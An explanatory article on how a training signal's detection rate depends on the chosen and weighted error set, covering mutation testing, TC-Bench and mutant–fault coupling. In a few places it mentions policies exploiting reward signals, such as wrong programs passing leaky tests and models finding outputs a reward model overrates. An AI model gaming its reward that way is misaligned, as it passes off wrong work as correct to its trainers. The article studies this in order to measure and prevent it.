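# Choosing and weighting the errors against which a training signal's detection rate is measured

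## What a detection rate measures and what it divides by

A training signal is whatever scores a language model's outputs during training. For a model that writes code, it is usually a test suite. For other work, it may be a program that compares a final answer with a key, a reward model (a second network trained to predict which outputs people prefer), another language model acting as a judge, or a person with a marking scheme. All of these make mistakes, and people choosing between them usually compare their detection rates, the share of wrong outputs that each signal marks as wrong.

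An evaluator can compute a test suite's detection rate in an afternoon by running the tests on a collection of wrong programs and finding the percentage that fail. Nobody can list every wrong program that a model might write for a task, so the evaluator has to choose a finite collection. The evaluator also has to decide whether a program that crashes at once should count as much as one that damages a customer's data. Both choices affect the percentage, and a reader cannot recover either of them from it.

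### How a score changes a model

A model learning to write Python receives a prompt, such as "write a function that returns a sorted copy of a list", and produces a program piece by piece, drawing each piece at random according to probabilities it computes. Each prompt therefore has a distribution over possible programs, a few likely and most extremely unlikely. Researchers call the model, seen as this distribution, the policy. Reinforcement learning shifts the distribution toward programs with high scores.

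*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. The policy writes a group of programs for the same prompt, and the signal scores each one, say 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives each program its "advantage". Finally, it adjusts the policy's parameters to make programs with a positive advantage more probable and programs with a negative advantage less probable. The next round starts with fresh programs.

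Suppose that the policy writes eight sorting programs and three pass. The average score is 0.375, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. One of the three passing programs gives the wrong answer on lists with repeated values, but it passed because no test included such a list. The update uses only the scores, so this program gets the same advantage as the two correct ones and becomes more likely along with them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the signal accepts.

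DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with this method, sampling 16 outputs per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls the reward "the source of the training signal" and describes several kinds: a comparison of final answers for mathematics, predefined test cases for competition code, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. For code, the company had earlier used a reward model trained on pass/fail verdicts from test cases. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports that the verdicts themselves were noisy because some prompts had too few test cases, and that the reward model gave better results on in-house problems. For R1, the developers did not use reward models on reasoning tasks, because in large training runs policies tend to find outputs that such a model scores highly but that aren't good. A natural first question when choosing between a test suite and a reward model is which one catches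 more errors.

### Two error rates and their denominators

A signal can go wrong by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. To count either mistake, an evaluator needs a more trusted verdict on which outputs are wrong, which may come from a much larger test suite, an expert or a proof. Call this the reference judgement. Then:

- false acceptance rate = wrong outputs that the signal accepts ÷ all wrong outputs
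- false rejection rate = correct outputs that the signal rejects ÷ all correct outputs

Many papers call these the false positive rate and the false negative rate. The detection rate is one minus the false acceptance rate on the same set of wrong outputs.

Real signals lean in different directions. Gupta and Joshi, who survey 58 studies of such errors, cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A language model in the same role accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. (Youden's J, one minus both rates, combines them into a single figure that bears on whether to train at all.)

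A detection rate reported without a false rejection rate is easy to inflate, since a signal that rejects everything catches every error. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fed deliberately faulty outputs to several checkers, including jsonschema, an open-source tool for validating structured data. Jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong outputs, which would be a detection rate of 100%. But it had failed to parse any of them, so the result is no evidence that it can tell a good output from a bad one. The collection also had no correct outputs to divide by when calculating the false rejection rate, so Ray sensibly reports that rate as "N/A" instead of zero.

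An error rate depends on what it divides by. Suppose a policy writes 100 programs, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and the tests accept all the correct programs and 5 of the wrong ones. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is 5 out of 85, or 5.9%. Other audits divide by tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites one in which 25% to 28.5% of the coding tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. This figure cannot stand in for a false acceptance rate, because a task whose tests accept a single obscure wrong program counts the same as a task whose tests accept nearly everything.

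### The weighted formula

The general form of the detection rate is a weighted average:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{e \in E} w(e)\,d(e)}{\sum_{e \in E} w(e)}$$

E is the error set, the finite collection of wrong outputs that an evaluator uses. For each error e, d(e) is the probability that the signal catches it, and w(e) is its nonnegative weight. The weights must have a positive sum. The weighted false acceptance rate is 1 − D.

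If every error has a weight of 1, the formula gives the share of errors caught. The mutation score, an established measure in software testing, has this form. Its errors are mutants, which are copies of a correct program that a tool has altered by a fixed rule. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) defines the score as the number of mutants that a test suite exposes divided by the number that behave differently from the original. This definition implicitly gives every mutant a weight of 1.

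For a single program and a fixed test suite, d(e) can only be 0 or 1 because, as Zhang stresses, a suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. d(e) can be a fraction when the signal itself varies, as with tests on random inputs or a judge that gives the same program different verdicts on different days. It can also be a fraction when e stands for a whole kind of error, in which case d(e) is the share of those errors that the signal catches. d(e) is not the share of tests that fail. If a bug makes one test in a hundred fail, its "fault difficulty", as defined in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, would be 0.99, where 1 is the most difficult. But if the reward requires every test to pass, that one failure is enough to detect the bug, so d(e) is 1.

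The formula also separates an error's weight from its chance of being detected, which people conflate when they say that a test suite catches "the important bugs". In *Interpreting a Successful Testing Process*, Stoelinga and Timmer give each possible fault in a system three numbers: how severe it is, how likely developers are to have made it, and how likely it is to appear in a single run. The first two can inform w(e), and the third determines d(e). In their toy vending machine, one fault appears in 40% of runs, so two observations catch it with probability 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, regardless of its severity.

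*A Semantic Framework for Test Coverage*, by Brinksma, Stoelinga and Brandán Briones, uses a formula very like the weighted one. They assign a weight to each possible behaviour of a system, zero if the behaviour is correct and higher the worse the error, and measure a test suite by the weight of the errors it can detect, divided by the total weight. They argue that the weights have to come from outside, because the same bug matters far less in an electronic game than in the control system of a nuclear power plant.

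Their framework has to handle infinitely many possible errors, so the total weight must be kept finite. One of their solutions is to give an error less weight the longer the behaviour that leads to it. Coverage then depends heavily on how steeply the weights shrink. For any test length and any percentage, however small, the shrinkage can be set so that all tests up to that length together cover less than that percentage, provided that errors of some weight remain reachable however long the system runs. If the weights shrink very steeply, a few short tests can reach very high coverage. The finite formula above is similarly sensitive to the weights, because D is an average of the d(e), and an evaluator who is free to choose the weights can put it anywhere between the lowest of them and the highest.

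D describes the signal's verdicts, but it is not enough by itself to predict the effect of training. When Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a leaky test suite, wrong acceptances added 8.37 points to the training reward, yet on unseen tasks the model finished only 0.20 points behind one trained against stricter tests.

### One test suite, four detection rates

In this invented example, the task is again to return a sorted copy of a list, and wrong programs come in four kinds. Some crash, some return the values in the wrong order, and some drop duplicates. The rest return the right answer but also sort the caller's own list, overwriting data the caller wanted to keep.

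The tests draw a few short random lists on each run and compare what the function returns with the expected result. They catch a crash on every run and wrong order on nine runs in ten. They catch a dropped duplicate only when one of the random lists repeats a value, which is one run in five. They never catch overwriting of the input list, because the tests check only the returned list.

| Kind of error | Probability of detection | Mutants | Equal weight per kind | The policy's own wrong outputs | The policy's wrong outputs × cost |
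|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1.0 | 60 | 25 | 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Wrong order | 0.9 | 35 | 25 | 30 | 30 × 5 = 150 |
| Dropped duplicates | 0.2 | 5 | 25 | 58 | 58 × 5 = 290 |
| Overwritten data | 0 | 0 | 25 | 2 | 2 × 100 = 200 |
| **Detection rate** | | **92.5%** | **52.5%** | **48.6%** | **31.2%** |

For the mutants, the sum is 60 × 1.0 + 35 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.2 + 0 = 92.5 out of 100. In the last column, the tests catch 10 + 135 + 58 + 0 = 203 out of a total weight of 650, or 31.2%.

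Every column uses the same tests. The detection rate falls by nearly 44 points from the mutants to the policy's own outputs because the errors are different. The altering rules mostly produced crashes, while this policy's programs mostly fail to handle duplicates. The last two columns use the same 100 programs, but the final column weights each kind of failure, so the two programs that overwrite data carry 31% of the weight instead of 2%. Depending on the column, a developer could report a false acceptance rate of 7.5% or 68.8% with correct arithmetic.

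The choice also affects which test the developer adds next. Suppose there is time for only one. A test that always includes repeated values would raise the detection of dropped duplicates from 0.2 to 1.0, and a test that checks whether the caller's list has changed would raise the detection of overwriting from 0 to 1.0. On the mutants, the first test would add 4 points to the overall detection rate and the second would add none. Under equal weights, the first would add 20 points and the second 25. On the policy's own outputs, they would add 46.4 and 2, or 35.7 and 30.8 with costs included.

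The example simplifies reality by keeping the four detection probabilities fixed across the columns. A program scrambled by a rule may well be easier to catch than a policy's plausible near miss of the same kind. In that case, changing the error set would also change the probabilities d(e).

Near misses of this sort occur in practice. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a function that ChatGPT wrote for a benchmark problem that asked for the distinct elements two lists share, in sorted order. The function sorts the elements but then turns the result into a set, which does not preserve the order. It passed all of the benchmark's original tests for that problem, but it failed on a pair of identical lists containing 6, 8 and 1, one of the many inputs that Liu and colleagues generated. The original tests would have had a higher detection rate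 against an error set that lacked such programs than against one that included them.

Ray's experiment with math-verify, an open-source checker of mathematical answers, shows that an average detection rate can depend entirely on the mix of errors. The checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, a detection rate of 83.3%. It accepted all ten outputs that mentioned the right value somewhere in the prose but didn't state it as the final answer in the form that Ray's stricter checker required, and none of the other 50. Its detection rate would therefore fall from 100% to zero as the share of such outputs in the error set rose from none to all.

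The mix of faults can also decide which of two techniques scores higher. Strecker and Memon's *Faults' Context Matters* gives an example, based on an actual study, of two testing techniques that each detect 54% to 55% of a sample of faults. The first technique catches 42.8% of one class of fault and 46.7% of another, while the second catches 66.7% and 30.7%. Strecker and Memon then imagine a tester in whose program the first class has caused twice as many failures for users as the second. Weighting the classes two to one gives 44.1% for the first technique and 54.7% for the second, so she should choose the second. With the weights reversed, the first technique leads by 45.4% to 42.7%. They argue that a researcher who calls a sample of faults "representative" has already assumed which faults occur and in what proportions, and that treating all faults as equally important is itself a rating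 of their importance.

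## What counts as an error, and when two errors count as one

Before weighting errors, the evaluator has to decide which outputs belong in the error set. An output belongs there only if it is wrong according to the reference judgement, and several common kinds of output are debatable. The evaluator also has to decide whether eighty copies of one mistake count as eighty errors or one.

### Four hard cases

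Suppose a training signal for math problems extracts the final answer from each output and compares it with a key. An evaluator collects 100 outputs with plainly wrong answers, and the signal rejects 80 of them. Four other groups of 20 outputs each are disputed.

| Disputed group | The signal's verdict | Detection rate if the group counts as errors | Where the group goes otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
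| Right answer, faulty steps | Accepts all 20 | 80/120 = 66.7% | Correct outputs, rightly accepted |
| Right answer, forbidden format | Rejects all 20 | 100/120 = 83.3% | Correct outputs, wrongly rejected |
| Equivalent mutants | Accepts all 20 | 80/120 = 66.7% | Correct outputs, rightly accepted |
| Outputs the signal cannot parse | Rejects all 20 | 100/120 = 83.3% | A separate count of invalid outputs |

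The detection rate is 80% if the evaluator leaves out all four groups. It falls to 57.1% (80 of 140) if the evaluator includes only the two groups that the signal accepts, and rises to 85.7% (120 of 140) if the evaluator includes only the two that it rejects.

A model can reach the right answer through faulty steps, either because two mistakes cancel out or because a guess happens to be right. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting such an output is an error only if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning. A company training a model to tutor students would presumably call the output wrong, while one that needs only the final numbers might not. A signal that doesn't check the steps misses every error of this kind. Human judgments of the steps are also an unreliable reference. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of such judgments, are wrong.

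An output in the second group might give 0.5 where the prompt required a fraction. If another program will read the answer, the format is part of the task and the output is wrong. If only the value matters, the output is correct and the signal has falsely rejected it. Reclassifying the group therefore changes both the detection rate and the false rejection rate. Suppose the signal also accepts all 200 of the outputs that are undisputedly correct. Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false rejection rate, is 0.833 if the format counts. If only the value counts, the detection rate is 80%, the signal rejects 20 of 220 correct outputs, and J is 0.709. Such cases are common. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and they had been rejected most often because they differed from the key in language, formatting or notation.

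An equivalent mutant means the same as the original, such as 2/4 in place of 1/2, so no test can catch it. The mutation score should leave such mutants out, though *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021) also gives a less accurate version that keeps them in the denominator. To leave them out, somebody has to find them, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

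In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) looked by hand for equivalent mutants in an air traffic control simulator. In a module that handles angles, the hand-written tests caught 48 of 50 mutants. One of the two they missed subtracted 180 degrees from a direction where the original added 180, which gives the same direction. Canedo judged the other equivalent as well, so the suite scores 96% if equivalent mutants are counted as errors and 100% if they are excluded.

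A judgement that a mutant is impossible to catch can be wrong. Canedo sampled 30 of the 165 mutants in another module that had survived every test, and at first classed six of them as impossible to catch. Four of the six could in fact be caught. They differed from the original only at exact values, which seemed never to occur in a simulation of continuous motion but do occur because the tests often place aircraft at round-number positions. Canedo wrote four new tests that caught all four mutants, and the share of the sample classed as uncatchable fell from 20% to 6.7%.

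Outputs that a checker cannot parse have a parallel in software testing. Stryker Mutator's *Mutant states and metrics*, the documentation of a mutation testing tool, classes a mutant that causes a compile or runtime error as invalid and leaves it out of the score. This makes sense for mutants, which exist only to try out the tests, but a policy really did produce its unparseable output, and a user could do nothing with it. Still, rejecting such an output proves little about the checker, as with Ray's jsonschema result. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the rate of invalid responses alongside the two error rates, which keeps the easy rejections visible without mixing them into the detection rate. Some of these outputs may not be failures of reasoning, since an answer cut off by a length limit might have been right if finished. The survey cites evidence that penalising such cut-off outputs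 adds noise to the reward.

### Code that the tests never run

An evaluator can also exclude errors in code that the tests never run. Stryker's documentation defines one score as the number of detected mutants divided by all valid mutants, and another as the same number divided by only the mutants in code that the tests run.

Whether to count mutants in code that the tests never run makes a large difference in one of Canedo's modules, which computes aircraft holding patterns. A suite of randomised tests caught 12 of 46 mutants there, or 26.09%. The suite never ran the code containing 17 of the mutants, and excluding those raises the score to 12 of 29, or 41.38%. Canedo reports both figures without arguing for either. After a repair to the tests, the score was 45.65% with all mutants counted and 72.41% with only the covered ones. The repair therefore raised the full score by about 20 points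 and the covered-only score by about 31, but comparing the old covered-only score with the new full score would show a gain of only 4.

The covered-only score, which leaves out errors in code the tests never run, helps a tester decide whether to write better checks or reach more code. For a training signal, the denominator should include those errors, because a policy that writes nonsense in a function the tests never call still gets the full reward.

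### Mistakes in the reference judgement

The reference judgement may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gathered a model's supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% of which turned out to be correct because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. (In another case they cite, only about half of a test suite's apparent false acceptances were truly wrong code.)

Suppose 1,000 outputs are labelled wrong, but 164 of them are correct. A signal that accepts those 164 and catches 800 of the remaining 836 has a true detection rate of 95.7%, but its rate measured against the labels is 80%. If it also rejected all 164 correct answers, its measured rate would rise to 96.4%, so unreliable labels can make a signal that rejects correct answers look good.

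The denominator of the detection rate includes only errors that the reference judgement can detect. Canedo's simulator includes a collision-avoidance system, which should tell one of two converging aircraft to climb and the other to descend. A late step in the system's calculation could override these instructions and send both aircraft upward. The log copied the instructions from an earlier step, and it showed opposite instructions in all 147 recorded activations. An evaluator who relied on the log would have left this error out of the set, so missing it would not have lowered any training signal's detection rate.

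### Outputs, programs, tasks and failure patterns

After deciding which outputs are wrong, the evaluator must still decide what to count. Suppose a policy produces 100 wrong outputs across two coding tasks. The 80 wrong outputs on the first task are copies of only four different programs, all of which fail the same reference tests. The 20 on the second task contain six different programs, with four different patterns of failed reference tests. The training signal catches all 80 wrong outputs on the first task. On the second, it catches one pattern, which covers two programs and 10 outputs.

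| Unit | Caught | Total | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Distinct programs | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Tasks on which the signal catches every wrong output | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Patterns of failed tests | 2 | 5 | 40% |

Averaging the two tasks' detection rates, 100% and 50%, gives another figure, 75%. A list of error types would provide another unit to count by, with each type counting once.

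Counting outputs estimates how much wrong work will earn a reward. Counting tasks shows how many tasks give the policy a chance to earn a reward for a wrong output. Counting distinct programs is an awkward compromise, because renaming a variable is enough to make a new program. Counting failure patterns ignores such differences, but it requires a reference suite with enough tests to distinguish one mistake from another.

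The purpose of counting errors can justify a coarse unit. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes a system that shows programmers at most one mutant per line of code. On more than 90% of the lines with several mutants, the tests either caught all of them or missed all of them, so the extra mutants added almost no information. One mutant per line is enough because the system only has to draw attention to poorly tested lines and does not compute a mutation score.

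### Redundant mutants

A test that catches N duplicate mutants gets credit for N when it should get credit for one. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) points out that N duplicates that no test catches also distort the score, because they make the remaining work look N times as large. Suppose a suite catches five of ten different mutants. Its score rises from 50% to 75% if one of the caught mutants appears eleven times, and falls to 25% if one of the missed mutants does.

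An error can be redundant without exactly duplicating another. In the list-sorting task, every test that catches a program that drops repeated values also catches one that always crashes, so the crash adds nothing to what the evaluator can learn about the tests. Researchers say that the first program subsumes the second. *Cerebro* (2021) defines the subsuming mutation score as the share of mutants that a test suite catches, counting only those that some test can catch and that no harder mutant subsumes. The subsumed mutants it leaves out are each at least as easy to catch as one it keeps, so they tend to inflate the ordinary score.

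A large gain in detection rate can come from only a few separate faults, as it did in Canedo's waiting-pattern module. The tests had compared the width of the racetrack with a value calculated from the aircraft's speed, so a mutant that changed the speed changed both sides of the comparison and passed. When Canedo calculated the expected width from the published speed limits instead, the suite caught eight more mutants, which raised its score from 13 of 46 to 21 of 46. All eight failed exactly the same three tests, and six of them were edits to a single expression. Canedo calls them one symptom counted eight ways. If the eight count as one and the other 38 mutants are still counted separately, the score rises from 13 of 39 to 14 of 39, a gain of 2.6 percentage points instead of 17.4. But the suite has only 13 tests, and a larger one might have distinguished some of the eight.

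*Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) reports that two groups found most of the mutants from the common tools MuJava and Proteum to be redundant. Redundant mutants can overturn the result of a comparison. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) reviews several examples, including work by Kintis and colleagues on techniques that save time by using fewer mutants. These techniques scored well on all the mutants but badly on the non-redundant ones, because the easy mutants had hidden what the techniques missed. The same review cites *Threats to the validity of mutation-based test assessment*, a large study by Papadakis, Henard and colleagues (2016), as evidence that the conclusions of arbitrary experiments can change once researchers account for subsumed mutants.

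The ordinary mutation score can still be useful, even though redundancy among mutants can change which technique wins. P. Zhang and colleagues judged several measures of test suites against real faults, and the best were the mutation score and the subsuming mutation score, which leaves out redundant mutants.

### TC-Bench and the rank of a matrix

*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to tests written by language models. Its benchmark, TC-Bench, uses official tests and many wrong submissions from programming contests. Each problem has a matrix with a row for every wrong program and a column for every official test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. A program's row is its failure signature.

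Here is a small invented matrix for the sorting task.

| Wrong program | Repeated values | Negative numbers | Empty list | Caller's list unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drops duplicates | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: sorts by absolute size | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: does both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: crashes on an empty list and overwrites the caller's list | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a sum of multiples of the others. Row C is row A plus row B, so the rank is less than 4. No two of rows A, B and D have a 1 in the same column, so none of them is a sum of multiples of the other two. The rank is therefore 3, even though there are four different signatures. The columns of a matrix always have the same rank as the rows, and Luo and colleagues use this rank as an upper limit on the number of tests needed to tell the signatures apart.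 Here the first three tests are enough, because the fourth column repeats the third.

A basis is a set of independent rows as large as the rank. This matrix has three bases: A, B and D; A, C and D; and B, C and D. A training signal that tests only repeated values and the empty list catches A, C and D, which is 75% of the errors in the full matrix. Its detection rate is 100% on the basis A, C and D, but 66.7% on either of the others. The detection rate therefore depends on which basis is chosen, even though all three contain the same number of errors.

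Luo and colleagues make this choice with a method called WrongSelect, which looks for the basis whose signatures overlap least. It measures the overlap of two programs as the number of tests that both fail divided by the number that at least one fails. A and B have an overlap of 0, and A and C have an overlap of 1/2. The basis made up of A, B and D has an average overlap of 0 across its pairs, and the other two bases each have an average of 1/6, so WrongSelect would pick A, B and D. Real matrices have too many bases to check them all, so the method starts from a random basis and repeatedly makes the swap that reduces the average overlap most, until no swap reduces it further. It then repeats the search from other random bases and keeps the best result.

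Luo and colleagues kept only C++ programs that returned a wrong answer, excluding submissions that the contest judges had marked as crashes or timeouts. This reduced 554,056 wrong programs to 282,458. They then applied three filters. They dropped any problem with a test that every wrong program fails, since that test alone would earn a perfect score. They also dropped programs that fail more than 80% of the tests, and then any problem whose remaining matrix has a rank below 5. The filters left 33,846 programs, which WrongSelect reduced to 13,400. The finished benchmark has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems.

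On a subset of 100 problems, Luo and colleagues had Claude 4 write code that generated random and extreme inputs. The resulting tests caught nearly 100% of all the wrong programs but just over 50% of those in TC-Bench. Scores on a random sample of 20 wrong programs per problem were close to those on the full collection, because a random sample keeps roughly the same mix of easy and hard errors. On the whole benchmark, the best combination of language model and method tested caught an average of 62.96% of the wrong programs, with each problem weighted equally.

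Luo and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to redundant errors, but the drop from nearly 100% to about 50% does not measure redundancy alone, because the selection also made the errors harder to detect. The 80% rule removes the easiest programs whether or not they are duplicates. Selecting for low overlap also favours programs that fail few tests, as when A and B were chosen over C.

Programs with the same signature can also contain different mistakes. One problem in the benchmark asks for the smallest and largest values in a window that slides along a list, and WrongSelect reduced its 96 wrong programs to 8. Luo and colleagues inspected a group of programs with identical signatures and concluded that they shared a root cause, flawed comparisons that left outdated values in a queue. That roughly describes the effect, but the mistakes behind it differed. One program compared new values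 with the wrong end of the queue, while another looked up a position in the wrong array, so a new test could catch one and miss the other.

The eight selected programs also show that rank prunes less than subsumption does. One of them fails only the eighth official test, and three others fail that test along with more. All four signatures are independent, so WrongSelect can keep all four programs, whereas subsumption would discard the three that are easier to detect. Subsumption would leave only four of the eight programs overall. Luo and colleagues defend including the easier programs because they give partial credit to a test generator that can produce medium-sized inputs but not the largest ones.

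### The frequency that duplicates carry

Counting each pattern once discards how often it occurs, and whether this matters depends on where the copies came from. An expression with eight mutants can be edited in eight places, but that number doesn't measure how often a policy will get the expression wrong. The duplicates behind TC-Bench come from human contestants, so their frequencies describe how people fail. Someone training a model loses little by discarding either count.

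If 80 of the policy's own 100 wrong outputs share a signature, that share is an estimate of what the policy will write in the next round of training. In the two-task example, the signal accepts 10 of the 100 wrong outputs, but a developer who knew only the 40% detection rate for patterns might expect it to accept 60. The pattern rate is more useful for finding blind spots in a test suite, because the 90% detection rate for outputs comes mostly from one mistake that the suite catches every time.

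An evaluator can compute both rates by storing each pattern once, with the number of outputs that showed it. Setting every weight w(e) in the formula to 1 gives the pattern rate of 40%, and setting each w(e) to the number of outputs that showed the pattern gives the output rate of 90%.

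## Errors made by rule: mutation operators and planted bugs

An evaluator who has no collection of wrong outputs can make one. A tool can turn a single correct program into hundreds of wrong ones in a few minutes by applying fixed rules, and people can plant subtler bugs by hand. Either way, the evaluator knows what the error is and where it is, which makes it easier to tell whether the signal caught it. It is harder to know whether a signal that catches these errors also catches those a policy makes on its own.

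### Mutation analysis, step by step

Mutation analysis needs a correct program, a test suite and a list of mutation operators, which are rules for altering the program. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) uses four classes of operator. The first replaces a whole-number constant with 0, 1, −1 or a neighbouring value. The second swaps a symbol such as + or < for another of the same kind, the third negates the condition of an "if" or "while" statement, and the fourth deletes a statement.

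A tool goes through the program line by line and applies each operator wherever it fits, producing one mutant each time. The evaluator discards the mutants that do not compile, runs the tests on the rest, and computes the mutation score, leaving out equivalent mutants. Andrews and his co-authors treated a mutant as equivalent if no test in a large pool detected it.

*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on mutation testing, gives the example of a function that finds the smaller of two numbers by returning a if a < b and b otherwise. Changing < to > produces a mutant that returns the larger number. Deleting the "if" statement produces one that always returns b. Changing < to ≤ only matters when the numbers are equal, and the result is the same either way, so only the first two mutants are worth catching. A test with a = 2 and b = 1 catches the first but misses the second, since b is the correct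 answer, so its mutation score is 50%. A test with a = 1 and b = 2 catches both and scores 100%.

Now suppose that a model writes a function that compares the numbers' absolute values, so that given −5 and 2 it returns 2 instead of −5. This function passes the test with the perfect score. A longer list of operators would have exposed the gap in the test. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues, 2018) describes a popular set of five operators that includes absolute-value changes. Applied to the correct function, such an operator could change a < b to |a| < b or to a < |b|, and only a test with a negative number can catch either mutant. With these two mutants added, the test on 1 and 2 catches two of four, so its score falls from 100% to 50% although the test is unchanged.

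### Two assumptions about mistakes

A mutation score is of little use unless it predicts how well the tests catch errors that no tool made. Researchers usually justify that inference with two assumptions. The first, the competent programmer assumption, is that people write nearly correct programs, so their mistakes are small. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that catch simple faults also catch most complex ones.

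Language models do make small slips. The ChatGPT function from the first section, which sorted a list and then lost the order by turning it into a set, was one step away from correct. But a model can also misread the task. Asked for average spending per customer, it might write a flawless program that computes average spending per order. Mutants don't cover this kind of error. Google's researchers write in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* that mutants help to assess whether a programmer has implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether it was the right algorithm.

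A misreading can still be easy to catch if the test data include customers with several orders, because the first test will probably fail. But if every customer has exactly one order, the two averages agree and the program receives full reward. The mutation score won't reflect this difference unless one of the operators happens to turn the right average into the wrong one.

A real error by ChatGPT puts the coupling effect in doubt. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows a function that should open files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's full path begins with the text "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called /safedir2. Suppose we start with a correct version that compares whole folder names, and make one mutant by deleting the check and another by reversing it. A test that requests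 a file inside the folder and a test that requests a file somewhere else entirely are enough to catch both mutants, but ChatGPT's function passes both tests. Catching its error takes a third test, which requests a file from a folder whose name starts the same way, and neither mutant gives a reason to write that test.

Earlier research had supported the coupling effect by showing that tests that caught simple mutants also tended to catch programs that combined several of the same alterations. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) points out that this left open whether programmers' real mistakes are coupled to simple mutants.

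### Mutants and real faults

Andrews and colleagues compared how often test suites catch mutants with how often they catch real faults. They mainly studied Space, a program of about 5,900 lines developed at the European Space Agency, with 38 faults found during testing and operation. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests from a pool of 13,585 and measured each suite on the 38 faults and on about a tenth of the program's 11,379 compiled mutants. The median suite caught 76% of the faults and 75% of the mutants.

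The two medians are about as close as such figures get, though they come from one program. The suites' detection rates also varied much more on the faults (from 53% to 97%) than on the mutants (from 65% to 82%). Some of that spread is inevitable with only 38 faults, since each one changes a suite's rate by 2.6 percentage points. But equal medians don't show whether the suites that caught the most mutants also caught the most faults.

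In the other seven programs, experienced engineers had planted the faults by hand. The suites' detection rate there was 6 to 34 points higher on mutants than on planted faults, and 22 points higher on average. Andrews and colleagues favour the explanation that the planted faults were unusually hard to find. The people who assembled them had thrown out about 38% of the candidates for being too easy to detect and another 18% for being too hard.

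Nine years later, Just and colleagues studied far more real faults. They searched the histories of five Java programs for bug fixes, found 1,179 candidates, and kept the 357 faults they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes. For each fault, they compared pairs of test suites that differed only by one test that exposes the fault. If this test also caught mutants that the smaller suite had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants. They found at least one coupled mutant for 73% of the faults.

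A new test that runs code no earlier test ran will catch mutants there almost regardless of what it checks. Just and colleagues found that 94% of the 222 added tests that ran new statements caught new mutants, with an average of 28 each. Of the 258 that ran no new statements, 59% caught new mutants, with an average of 2. For a training signal whose tests already run all of the code, the lower figures are the better guide.

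The evidence on real faults in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, the Google study, comes from an analysis of 1,502 high-priority bugs and almost 400,000 mutants. This analysis is separate from the study's better-known dataset of almost 15 million mutants, which comes from six years of records about how developers respond when a tool shows them mutants. For the bug analysis, the researchers generated mutants in the lines that each bug fix had changed. They counted a bug as coupled if the tests that came with the fix caught at least one mutant that the earlier tests had missed. This was true of 1,043 bugs, or about 70%.

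Both teams then examined uncoupled faults by hand and asked what kind of operator would have helped.

| | Five Java programs (2014) | Google (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 357 | 1,502 |
| Coupled to at least one mutant | 262 | 1,043 |
| Not coupled | 95 | 459 |
| Uncoupled faults that the researchers examined | 95 | 50 |
| A stronger form of an existing operator would help | 25 | 14 |
| A new operator would help | 7 | 13 |
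| No suitable operator | 63 | 23 |

One of the Java faults came from searching text for the first full stop instead of the last, and another from passing the right values to a function in the wrong order. Better operators could imitate both. The faults in the last row are more of a problem. They make up 18% of all the Java faults and, if Google's sample of 50 is typical, about 14% of Google's bugs. Google's examples include subtle changes to configurations and mistakes in higher-level specifications.

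These results decently support using mutants as stand-ins for bugs that human programmers make, notice and fix. All three studies leave out bugs that nobody noticed, and none tests code written by a language model.

### Coupling and correlation

A fault is coupled to mutants if a test that exposes the fault also catches at least one mutant that the earlier tests missed. Mutant detection correlates with fault detection if, across many test suites, those that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults. Every fault can be coupled to a mutant even when there is no useful correlation.

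Suppose a program has 1,000 mutants and ten possible real faults. Each fault is coupled to two mutants of its own, and the other 980 mutants are unrelated to the faults. One test suite catches 900 of the 980 and none of the 20, so its mutation score is 90% but it finds no real faults. A second suite catches 500 of the 980 and all of the 20, so it finds all ten faults with a score of 52%.

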